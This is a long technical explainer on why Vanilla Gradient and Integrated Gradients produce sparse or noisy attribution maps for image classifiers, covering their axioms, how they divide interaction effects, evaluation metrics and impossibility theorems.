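# Why Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients give sparse, noisy maps of image classifiers and miss features made of many pixels

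## What the two methods compute and what they are accused of

Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients (IG) are methods for explaining why a neural network put an image in a certain class. Both give every pixel a score for its part in the prediction. The scores make up an attribution map, which software usually draws as a heatmap over the image. Developers use these maps to find out, for example, whether a classifier recognises a boat by its hull or by the water around it. The methods date from 2013 and 2017, and people still use both. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call gradient-based methods a fundamental tool for scoring input features, but say the results can be fragile.

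The maps often look like a scatter of isolated bright pixels. Many researchers take this as a sign that the methods miss what the network responds to, such as edges, textures and parts of objects, which exist only in combinations of pixels. Whether this inference holds depends on what the methods compute and which of several complaints the critic is making.

### From pixels to a class score

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has an official IG tutorial built around a classifier called Inception V1. That network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers, and returns 1,001 numbers, one for each class it knows. Between the two lies a stack of layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write such a network as

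$$f(x) = W^m \phi\big(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^m$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear step, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, fit the same formula. Without $\phi$, all the layers together would reduce to a single weighted sum, in which every pixel has one fixed weight and attribution is trivial. The nonlinear steps let the network respond to combinations of pixels, but they also mean that a pixel no longer has a fixed weight to read off.

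The network computes a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score rather than the probability to generate images typical of a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Others differentiate the probability, as the TensorFlow tutorial does. The formulas are the same either way, and here $f$ denotes the class score.

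### Vanilla Gradient

Simonyan and colleagues, who introduced the map now called Vanilla Gradient, began with a linear classifier. If the class score is $w^Tx+b$, the size of each weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score:

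$$\mathrm{VG}_i(x_0)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x=x_0}$$

Backpropagation computes all the derivatives at once. The software runs the image forward through the network, then uses the chain rule to work back from the class score to the pixels. At each ReLU, the derivative passes through if the unit's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, while *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) sums the three absolute values.

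The resulting map measures sensitivity, so a pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. This is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent they did. The team used maps from a network trained only on image labels to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, with an error of 46.4%. The winner, which was not restricted to image labels, had an error of 29.9%. The team already recognised that a map might mark only the most telling part of an object, so they used its top 5% of pixels to build a colour model of the object and filled in the rest with a segmentation program.

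### Integrated Gradients

If the class score levels off before the full image is reached, small changes to the image hardly affect it. The derivative at that point then gives every pixel a score near zero, including the pixels that made the class score rise. A region where the class score hardly changes although the image does is called saturation, and it occurs in real classifiers as well as in textbook functions.

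Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed IG as the remedy. IG needs a second image for comparison, the baseline, which stands for the absence of information and is usually black (a choice with large effects of its own). It then moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real image $x$ and averages the derivatives along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

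No one can solve this integral exactly for a deep network, so programs replace it with a Riemann sum:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In practice, a program makes $m$ interpolated images, which with a black baseline are just the photograph at increasing levels of brightness. It backpropagates through the network once for each image, averages the derivatives at each pixel, and multiplies each average by how much that pixel changed from the baseline to the photograph. With $m = 50$ steps, the map takes about 50 times as much computation as a Vanilla Gradient map. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, but according to TensorFlow, some cases need thousands.

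A function of two pixels shows how integration can repair the gradient. Let $f=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, with the image at $(1,1)$ and the baseline at $(0,0)$. At the image the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so both derivatives are zero and Vanilla Gradient gives $(0,0)$. IG averages the derivatives along the straight path, where the image at step $\alpha$ is $(\alpha,\alpha)$. Both derivatives equal 1 until $\alpha=1/2$ and zero after that, so each average is 1/2. Each pixel changed by 1, so IG gives $(1/2,1/2)$. In a 50-step sum, 24 of the points fall before $\alpha=1/2$, so each pixel gets 0.48 (counting the undefined derivative at $\alpha=1/2$ as zero) and the total is 0.96 instead of 1.

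IG satisfies a property called completeness, which means that the pixel scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to add up the scores and raise $m$ if the sum is off.

Completeness is one of the axioms that were the main motivation for "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017). When a map looks wrong, either the network or the method may be at fault, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could not think of an experiment that reliably showed which. So they listed properties that any method should have and looked for a method that had them.

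- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and get different class scores, that pixel must receive a nonzero score. A companion axiom demands a zero for any pixel on which the function does not depend.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same map, however different their insides.
- Linearity: the map for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps.
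- Symmetry: two pixels that the function treats interchangeably, with equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores.

Vanilla Gradient fails the sensitivity test, as the example shows. DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, two other methods of the time, handle flat regions by taking large steps instead of derivatives, but they can give different maps for two equivalent networks. IG passes every test on the list. A proof in the 2017 paper also shows that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to image, only IG always respects symmetry.

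The axioms don't single out IG if a method may average over several paths. Other methods then satisfy them too, and their results can differ a lot. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zero, IG gives the whole score to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the pixels on one at a time in every possible order, gives each pixel half. Sundararajan and colleagues grant that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. Wang and colleagues note that requiring the scores to add up to the prediction gives one equation with one unknown per input, so infinitely many maps satisfy it. For Inception V1, that equation has 150,528 unknowns. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that an attribution is meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path, and they want every study to report those choices.

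The early evidence that IG's maps were better on real photographs was visual. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a precursor by the same team, compared them with gradient maps for an Inception network and called it "quite evident" that IG's maps captured the important features better. The 2017 paper made a similar comparison on a few images. Neither comparison shows whether a map is right about the network or just matches what a person would look at.

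### Interactions and high-level features

The methods are accused of hiding joint effects. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) defines these using the standard statistical concept of an interaction. A function has an interaction over a group of pixels if it does not equal any sum of functions that each leave out one of those pixels. For two pixels, this means that $f$ does not have the form $g(x_1)+h(x_2)$. Any function of that form satisfies $f(1,0)+f(0,1)=f(1,1)+f(0,0)$. For the saturated function $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, because once one pixel is on, turning on the other adds nothing. The function therefore contains an interaction.

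An edge is the simplest case that matters for vision. A unit that computes $\max(0,\,L-R)$ from two neighbouring pixels, left and right, responds when the left is bright and the right is dark. It outputs zero when both are bright, both are dark, or the order is reversed. The totals are 1 and 0, so this too is an interaction, and a bright left pixel indicates an edge only if the right pixel is darker. A realistic edge detector adds up such differences along a line of pixels, and later layers combine edges into textures and parts of objects. A high-level feature is any such pattern that the network detects in a combination of pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) developed a way to display the image patterns that excite the units of any given layer, so researchers can see these features instead of guessing what they are.

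For the edge input $(1,0)$, Vanilla Gradient assigns the two pixels 1 and −1, which appear equally bright when the map shows absolute values. IG with a black baseline assigns them 1 and 0, because the dark pixel doesn't change along the path. Both maps mark the edge, but neither shows that the two pixels matter only as a pair.

In the closing remarks of their 2017 paper, IG's inventors conceded that they had "not addressed the interactions between the input features". TensorFlow's tutorial lists the same limitation. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) argues that for many tasks a list of important features is not enough to understand a model, and extends IG to pairs of features. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework in which both methods, along with six others, amount to fitting a linear model to the network around an image, and differ in which surrounding inputs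 they take into account. A linear model cannot represent interactions between pixels because it is a sum of single-pixel terms.

Mehrotra and colleagues go further, writing that most attribution methods capture only the contribution of each feature in isolation. That claim is too strong for IG. In the saturated example, switching on a single pixel in the black image changes the score by 1, and switching off a single pixel in the full image changes it by 0. IG's value of 1/2 differs from both because it includes a share of the joint effect, but the map doesn't separate that share from the rest of the pixel's value. *AGOP as Explanation* states that IG can fail on multiplicative interactions, where the derivative for each pixel is small even if the pixel carries the signal. Completeness limits this failure, because whatever the product adds to the class score must appear somewhere in the map.

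*Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (2022) gives another version of the criticism, that IG works on the network's input and may miss features that arise in hidden layers. *Cluster Paths* (2025) distinguishes the parts of an image a network uses, which pixel maps can show, from the concepts it responds to. Its example is four photographs of faces. The maps mostly marked the hair on the two that the network classified correctly, and the eyes, noses and mouths on the two it got wrong. Four images are very few, and they arguably support pixel maps as much as they count against them, because anyone who saw the maps would have learnt that the network had used the wrong part of the picture.

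### Sparse maps and noisy maps

Sparse and noisy are separate complaints, although the same picture can provoke both. A map is sparse if most of its total score lies on few pixels. The usual measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, give it as

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\lVert\phi\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

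where $\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute score among $d$ pixels and $\lVert\phi\rVert_1$ is the sum of them all. An even map has $G=0$, and a map with everything on one pixel comes very close to 1. A rule of thumb follows from the formula. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels shares the whole score equally and the rest get nothing, then $G=1-p$.

On ImageNet photographs, Mehrotra and colleagues measured Gini indices between 0.60 and 0.81 for IG, depending on the network. A map spread evenly over 19 to 40% of the image would have the same values, so IG's maps are much less concentrated than a few isolated dots. Mehrotra and colleagues call these maps "diffuse and noisy" and treat a higher Gini index as better. Suwal and colleagues, whose team shares three members with Mehrotra's, had found IG's maps consistently sparser than those of Vanilla Gradient on a ResNet-18, a mid-sized classifier,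 trained on ten ImageNet classes. The findings are compatible because Suwal's team compared IG with Vanilla Gradient, while Mehrotra's compared it with methods built to pick out compact regions. In this literature, "sparse" can be praise or criticism, so a reader has to check which is meant.

Sparseness is often a virtue in a map. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, name it as one of two virtues of an explanation: features that hardly matter should get hardly any score, so that a person can take in the rest. This is right whenever the model uses few pixels. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, the scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with positive scores around the rim and negative scores inside. Because lesions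 are small, a map that highlighted the whole retina would have been worse. But if a network relied on the texture of an animal's entire coat, a map of twenty bright pixels would be misleading.

A map is noisy if its scores vary from pixel to pixel without a matching difference in how the pixels affect the prediction. Noise is harder to establish than sparsity, because one has to know what those effects are. A ragged look is weak evidence, since the network's own response may be ragged, but much of the literature still judges noise by eye. Suwal and colleagues call Vanilla Gradient the noisier of the two methods after inspecting maps of a church, a spaniel and a parachute. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) suggests that IG is noisy because the straight path introduces an image's coarse structure and fine detail at the same rate, though the two may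 affect the gradients quite differently. Stability, the other virtue Chalasani and colleagues discuss, is a related idea. A stable map changes little when the image changes a little, but it can still be noisy in the sense used here.

The Gini index, the standard measure of sparsity, cannot detect the noise that people object to, which is isolated points with gaps between them. The index ignores position, so shuffling all the pixels of a map doesn't change it. A compact patch on a dog's face gets the same score as an equal number of specks scattered over the lawn.

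### Deletion and insertion tests

A map is faithful if it agrees with how the model behaves when pixels change, and researchers usually test this by removing or adding pixels and measuring the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe the two usual tests in *RISE*. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant grey, starting with those the map scores highest, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A good map makes the probability fall steeply, which gives a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. Both areas lie between 0 and 1. Altering the image can itself affect the output. An oval patch pasted on a plain canvas can make a classifier predict a balloon, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion. Sundararajan and colleagues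 had already objected that the classifier's score may drop merely because the network was not trained on such images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better at deletion and more spread-out maps do better at insertion, so a sparse map can score well on one test and badly on the other even though its faithfulness is the same in both. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after a small share of the pixels, in one case 3.6%, which makes their results hard to compare with others.

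ROAD, a relative of the deletion test, replaces deleted pixels with noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall earns a higher score. Mehrotra and colleagues report ROAD next to the Gini index, and the two measures often disagree. When they raised their own method's limit from 250 to 5,000 pixels per group, the Gini index dropped from 0.99 to 0.85 while the ROAD score stayed between 0.37 and 0.42. On photographs of birds, IG's supposedly diffuse maps had Gini values of 0.57 to 0.67, against 0.89 to 0.92 for Archipelago, a method that scores whole regions, but IG had the better ROAD score on all four networks.

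## Mathematical results on what one score per pixel can say about joint effects

Mehrotra and colleagues criticize most attribution methods for capturing each feature only in isolation, and algebra partly explains this limitation. For simple functions, one can calculate the IG map by hand and see how it divides a joint effect among the inputs.

### How IG divides a product

Suppose the class score contains the term $x_1^a x_2^b$ and the baseline is black, so that both pixels start at zero. This term is a joint effect and nothing else, because it vanishes as soon as either pixel is black. Its derivative with respect to pixel 1 is $a\,x_1^{a-1}x_2^b$. At step $\alpha$ of the path both pixels have only a fraction $\alpha$ of their brightness, which multiplies the derivative by $\alpha^{a+b-1}$. Averaging over the path and multiplying by the pixel's change gives

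$$\mathrm{IG}_1=x_1\int_0^1 a\,\alpha^{a+b-1}x_1^{a-1}x_2^b\,d\alpha=\frac{a}{a+b}\,x_1^a x_2^b$$

Pixel 2 gets the remaining share, $b/(a+b)$. So IG divides the whole joint effect between the pixels in proportion to their exponents. In a product of more pixels, each pixel's share is its exponent divided by the sum of all the exponents.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that IG is the only method that divides products in this way and is also continuous, meaning that its scores for ever closer polynomial approximations of a function approach its scores for the function itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn sought new characterisations because the 2017 argument had a gap. Sundararajan and colleagues took symmetry to single out the straight path, but symmetry constrains a path only when two pixels have equal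 values in the image and equal values in the baseline, so the path may bend where the values differ. An extra axiom, that a change of units must not alter the scores, closes the gap for paths on which no pixel reverses direction.

Researchers disagree about whether a joint effect should be divided according to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$, which equals $2^{101}$, IG gives pixel 1 a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value, which splits every joint effect equally among its members, gives each pixel half. The two rules agree when every exponent is 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, consider the equal split unsophisticated, given how the function works. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, think the right split depends on what the inputs are. If the inputs are sums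 of money from several investors, whoever paid in more deserves more. But a bright pixel in a patch does not obviously contribute more to recognition than its darker neighbour, so they lean towards the equal split for images.

### The Taylor framework

Deng and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a framework for fourteen attribution methods. They replace the network with its Taylor polynomial, a sum of products like the one above, and separate the terms that involve one pixel from those that involve several. Each method assigns these terms to pixels by its own rule. Under IG, a pixel receives every term that involves it alone, plus a share of every joint term that includes it. Each joint term is divided entirely among the pixels it involves. Deng and colleagues therefore write that IG attributes the high-order terms "completely and reasonably". Gradient×Input, which multiplies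 the Vanilla Gradient by the pixel values, keeps only first-order terms.

This contradicts the claim that IG captures only separate effects. It does not refute Sarpong and Commey's milder criticism, made about text, that scores for single words ignore how a sentence's meaning arises from the words together. Even when IG counts a joint effect in full, the reader may not be able to find that effect in the map.

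*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework and gives the example of a classifier that recognises a study by the score $3\cdot\text{book}+2\cdot\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is visible. With all three objects in view, the score is 5. IG gives the book $3\tfrac23$ and the desk and lamp $\tfrac23$ each, which adds up to 5. Occlusion, which scores an object by how much the output falls when it is hidden, gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. These add up to 9 because each of the three objects gets the whole joint effect.

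The 2021 paper had listed this same occlusion method among those that ignore interactions. It expands the network around the image, where hiding one object changes only one variable, so no joint term contributes. The 2023 paper expands around the baseline, where an object's effect depends on which others are present. Whether a method "ignores interactions" therefore depends on the image from which they are measured. The same is true of Vanilla Gradient. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each derivative is 1 only because the other pixel is on, so the map contains the joint effect twice.

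A Taylor polynomial requires a smooth function, but classifiers built with ReLUs have kinks. Both papers by Deng's team address this in a footnote by replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that this substitution is harmless for the maps themselves: as the softplus gets sharper, the IG map of the smoothed network approaches that of the ReLU network, unless the path runs along a kink. The rule about exponents is less secure. Around a given baseline, the Taylor series of a very sharp softplus converges only about as far as the point where the unit would switch, so beyond the first kink the series provides no exponents to which the rule could apply.

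Joint effects have a definition that needs no series. For two pixels, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take

$$f(\text{both})-f(\text{only pixel 1})-f(\text{only pixel 2})+f(\text{neither})$$

where a missing pixel has its baseline value. For larger groups, a similar alternating sum runs over all the subsets. They prove that every function splits into such effects in exactly one way, and Deng and colleagues prove that their own joint terms add up to the same quantities. For the saturated function $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, each pixel alone adds 1 and the joint effect is −1. IG's score of 1/2 is the pixel's own effect plus half of the joint one.

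For the edge detector $\max(0,L-R)$, IG can assign the whole joint effect to one pixel. Suppose the bright pixel $L$ is 1 and the dark pixel $R$ is 0.2, so the output is 0.8. Against a black baseline, the bright pixel alone would give 1 and the dark pixel alone would give 0, so the joint effect is $0.8-1-0=-0.2$. IG gives $L$ a score of 1 and $R$ a score of −0.2, so the dark pixel receives the whole joint effect. If the dark pixel were fully black, the joint effect would be zero by definition, because a pixel at its baseline value counts as absent. An edge between white and black therefore has no interaction when measured from a black image, even though the detector compares two pixels.

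A hidden unit that affects the class score along IG's path also affects the map, because the derivative for each pixel runs through every hidden layer. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) repeats the claim that IG may miss features in hidden layers, which is wrong if it means that such features have no effect on the map. The claim is correct in another sense, because IG satisfies an axiom called implementation invariance. Two networks with the same outputs get the same map, even if only one of them uses edge detectors, so no method that satisfies this axiom can show which features a network has formed inside.

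### Three functions with the same map

IG adds a pixel's share of the joint effects to the pixel's own effect, so very different functions can get the same pixel scores. The three functions below all have a class score of 1 at the image $(1,1)$ and 0 at a black baseline.

| Function | IG map | Vanilla Gradient map | Joint effect | Class score with pixel 1 blackened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f=x_1x_2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
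| $g=(x_1+x_2)/2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1/2 |
| $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | −1 | 1 |

The product needs both pixels, the average lets each contribute separately, and the capped sum reaches its cap with either one. If a hand covered half of the object, the three models' outputs would differ, but IG gives all three the same scores. Vanilla Gradient does distinguish the capped sum, for which its map is blank. Its maps for $f$ and $g$ differ only in scale, and that difference disappears once a program stretches the scores to the full range of colours.

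The same ambiguity affects the deletion test. Blackening the pixels one at a time takes the class score through 1, 0, 0 for the product and 1, 1/2, 0 for the average, giving areas under the curve of 0.25 and 0.5. A smaller area counts as better, so the IG map would score twice as well on the product, although the two maps are identical and the one for the product leaves out more.

A pixel's share of a joint effect can also cancel its own effect. The function $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ equals 1 when exactly one pixel is on (the XOR pattern, which some researchers plant in test images). At $(1,1)$, each pixel's own effect of 1 cancels its half of the joint effect of −2, so IG gives both pixels zero. Yet blackening either pixel raises the class score from 0 to 1. Completeness does not rule this out, because the attributions only have to sum to zero.

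Two pixels have three effects, one each and one joint, but a map contains only two numbers for them. Any linear method must therefore give some different functions the same map, and a better rule for dividing the joint effect between the pixels would not change this. The shortage gets much worse with more pixels. The 150,528 inputs of Inception V1 form about 11.3 billion pairs, not counting larger groups, so methods that score interactions have to be selective about which ones they score.

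A method without completeness can still give the same scores to a function with an interaction and one without. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue for dropping completeness. They prove that if a method is complete and linear and gives zero to irrelevant features, its scores equal Gradient×Input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model, and for smooth models its bound grows with the model's curvature and the number of features. A photograph has so many inputs that the bound allows a remainder of almost any size. They consider the axioms too restrictive and instead build scores up from very simple functions. In one version, a pixel's score is the class score averaged over all possible values of the other pixels. At $(1,1)$ this gives (1/2, 1/2) for the product and (3/4, 3/4) for the average, so it distinguishes $f$ from $g$.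 But it gives $(x_1+x_2)/3$, which has no interaction, the same scores as the product.

This matters little to a user who only wants to know where to look. In each row of the table, both pixels deserve equal attention and IG gives them equal scores, but those scores don't show how the pixels work together.

### A large part against one stray pixel

Division also makes joint effects faint. The following is an illustration, not a model of a real classifier. Let a part of an object cover a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and let the class score be

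$$F=x_1x_2\cdots x_{400}+0.05\,x_{401}$$

with every pixel at 1 and a black baseline. The part is worth 1 and the stray pixel 0.05. By the rule for products, IG gives each pixel of the part 1/400, or 0.0025, so the stray pixel is twenty times as bright as any of them. On a heatmap scaled to its brightest point, the part that carries 95% of the class score is a barely visible haze. The ranking is also the reverse of what deletion would show. Blackening any one pixel of the part takes the score from 1.05 to 0.05, and blackening the stray pixel takes it only to 1.

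Vanilla Gradient does not dilute the part in this way. Each of the 400 derivatives is 1, compared with 0.05 for the stray pixel, so the patch stands out clearly. However, the scores for the part add up to 400 when the part is worth only 1, and the gradient fails when the class score has levelled off.

The product also makes IG hard to compute accurately. Along the path it equals $\alpha^{400}$, which stays below 0.01 until the image has almost 99% of its brightness. With 50 steps, the computation samples this rise only at the last point and gives each pixel of the part about 0.02, so the scores add up to 8 instead of 1. Getting within 5% would take about 4,000 steps. Checking the sum, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, would reveal the error. Even these inflated scores are lower than the stray pixel's.

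A map can be faint even when the pixels don't interact. Completeness and symmetry force any function of 400 interchangeable, equally bright pixels to give each pixel 1/400 of the function's value, so a plain average of the pixels gets the same map as the product. The scores are faint because a fixed total is spread over many pixels. Only the product's scores disagree with the effect of deleting a pixel, since deleting one from the average does lower the output by just 0.0025. Real networks probably lie somewhere between the two, because their units add up weighted inputs before each nonlinearity and losing one pixel seldom wipes out a whole part.

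The scores on the patch are faint, but they still add up to 1, so summing them over the region gives the full size of its effect. Sarpong and Commey report that fine-grained artefacts often dominate pixel maps of images, and that readable maps usually need smoothing or a method that adds up scores by region. The sum does not show whether the pixels acted jointly, and one must already know which pixels belong together.

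### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer about a model's behaviour from an attribution map. The user has one pixel's attribution score and wants to know how the output would respond if that pixel changed by at most $\delta$. For example, the user may want to know whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score, or whether the output depends on it at all. The paper treats this as a statistical test between two candidate behaviours, in which the user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models considered.

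The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, and so includes IG. Here linearity means only that, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own. There are two assumptions. The pixel must have room to vary, with a baseline value more than $\delta$ away from its present one. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that follow either behaviour near the image and continue in straight pieces outside that range, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Under these conditions,

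$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the map scores 0.5 on each and already reaches this limit, so no way of reading the map can guarantee a better result than chance.

A single pixel illustrates the idea of the proof. Let its brightness be 0.8, with a black baseline and $\delta=0.1$. In one model, the output rises from 0.3 at black to 0.7 at brightness 0.7, and then to 0.9 at brightness 0.9. In another, it rises from 0.3 at black to 0.9 at brightness 0.7, and then falls to 0.7 at brightness 0.9. Both outputs are 0.8 at the image, so completeness gives the pixel a score of $0.8-0.3=0.5$ in both models, even though brightening it raises the output in the first and lowers it in the second. One can give the pixel any score by changing the function somewhere between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the image, which leaves the behaviour the user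 asked about unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours, and extend the result to groups of features.

The theorem is an important result about IG, but its argument involves only one pixel and would hold even if pixels didn't interact. It concerns the mismatch between using a distant baseline and asking about small changes to the input. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient provably always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. This favours Vanilla Gradient, though local sensitivity is exactly what a derivative measures.

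A worst case may be contrived, so the paper also reports average error rates. For the family of one-feature models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, any complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for the slope at $x=1$ between a quarter and half of the time. This result requires a baseline where the average of $x^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1, which rules out black. With a black baseline and $n=2$, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 15%.

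The experiments used ten trained networks for each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, and three were small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and objects and animals (CIFAR-10). For 20 test examples and a sample of ten pixels, the team varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range. They recorded whether brightening or darkening it raised the output on average, and whether the output varied unusually much. Predictions of these effects from IG were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method, including Vanilla Gradient, did about as well as guessing.

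These are small, older networks, and few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of changing one pixel by 10%. MNIST digits are also mostly black background, where IG with a black baseline gives zero whatever the network computes, which may explain part of the failure. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that brightening a pixel in the image will raise the class score just because that pixel is bright in the heatmap.

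Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in ten pixels of a watermark can shift the output by more than 1%. For a single pixel, their formula gives 92% sensitivity after five evaluations. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so directly testing every combination in a patch of 400 pixels is infeasible.

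Taimeskhanov and Garreau offer a partial reply to the theorem, which they interpret as showing what happens when the assumptions are too general. They look for better-behaved scores by giving up completeness. Their reply traces the problem to an axiom that one can reject, though the theorem still holds for complete methods, the only ones it covers. The similarly named *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later proves that no ranking of features is faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes several equally good models, so the result is less relevant to the map of one fixed network.

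### A lower bound for models built from single-feature terms

Interactions are central to a theorem by You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*. They study self-attributing networks, whose prediction is by construction a sum of contributions, so that the explanation is part of the model. In the simplest kind, each contribution $\alpha_i$ belongs to one feature. The team asks how well such contributions can match a target function $f^*$ when one inserts a set $S$ of features into an empty input:

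$$\text{error}(S)=\Big|f^*(x_S)-f^*(0)-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\Big|$$

For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each pixel alone should add 0 and the two together should add 1. With contributions $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the errors are $|\alpha_1|$, $|\alpha_2|$ and $|1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2|$, and their sum is at least 1. The sum equals 1 when both contributions are 1/2 and also when both are 0.

The theorem concerns a sum of two overlapping products. With the features divided into three equal groups, the first product contains every feature in groups one and two, and the second contains every feature in groups two and three. You et al. frame finding the best contributions as a linear program and derive a lower bound on the total error over all possible sets of features. In their computations, the bound grew exponentially with the number of features. They conclude that models of this kind cannot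 handle even simple polynomials in many variables.

The total error grows exponentially, but so does the number of sets, so the average error per set is small. With 12 features there are 4,096 sets. If every contribution is zero, errors arise only for sets that contain a complete product, and they total 32, or less than 0.01 per set. The average keeps falling as features are added, because a random set almost always lacks some member of each product. Deletion is a harsher test, and a companion theorem covers it. In the 400-pixel product, blackening a random half of the patch removes the entire effect of 1, but the IG scores of the blackened pixels add up to only 0.5.

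The bound concerns models that compute their predictions from single-feature terms. An ordinary image classifier can combine pixels in any way, and IG describes it afterwards without limiting what it can compute. The bound would apply to an IG map only if someone used the scores to predict the effect of every possible set of pixels. Completeness does not support that use, because it guarantees the sum only for the full image. For models that add up contributions from groups of features, You and colleagues prove that the error can drop to zero with no more groups than the polynomial has terms. However, the groups must match the terms, and in a photograph they are not known in advance.

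## Measurements of the gradient inside deep classifiers

Two neighbouring pixels in the same patch of fur can get very different scores because of the gradient, which Vanilla Gradient displays directly and IG averages. Algebra explains how a map can spread a joint effect too thinly to see, but not this difference between neighbours. Since 2017, several teams have measured how the gradient behaves inside deep networks.

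### Why the gradient jumps

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. While no unit switches, the class score is a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient

$$\nabla f(x)=W^mD^{m-1}W^{m-1}\cdots D^1W^1$$

Here $D^l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The pixel values affect the gradient only by determining which units are on. If a small change to the image switches one unit, the gradient jumps, even though the class score changes continuously. The number of linear pieces in the score function can grow exponentially with depth, so the gradient of a deep network can jump in very many places.

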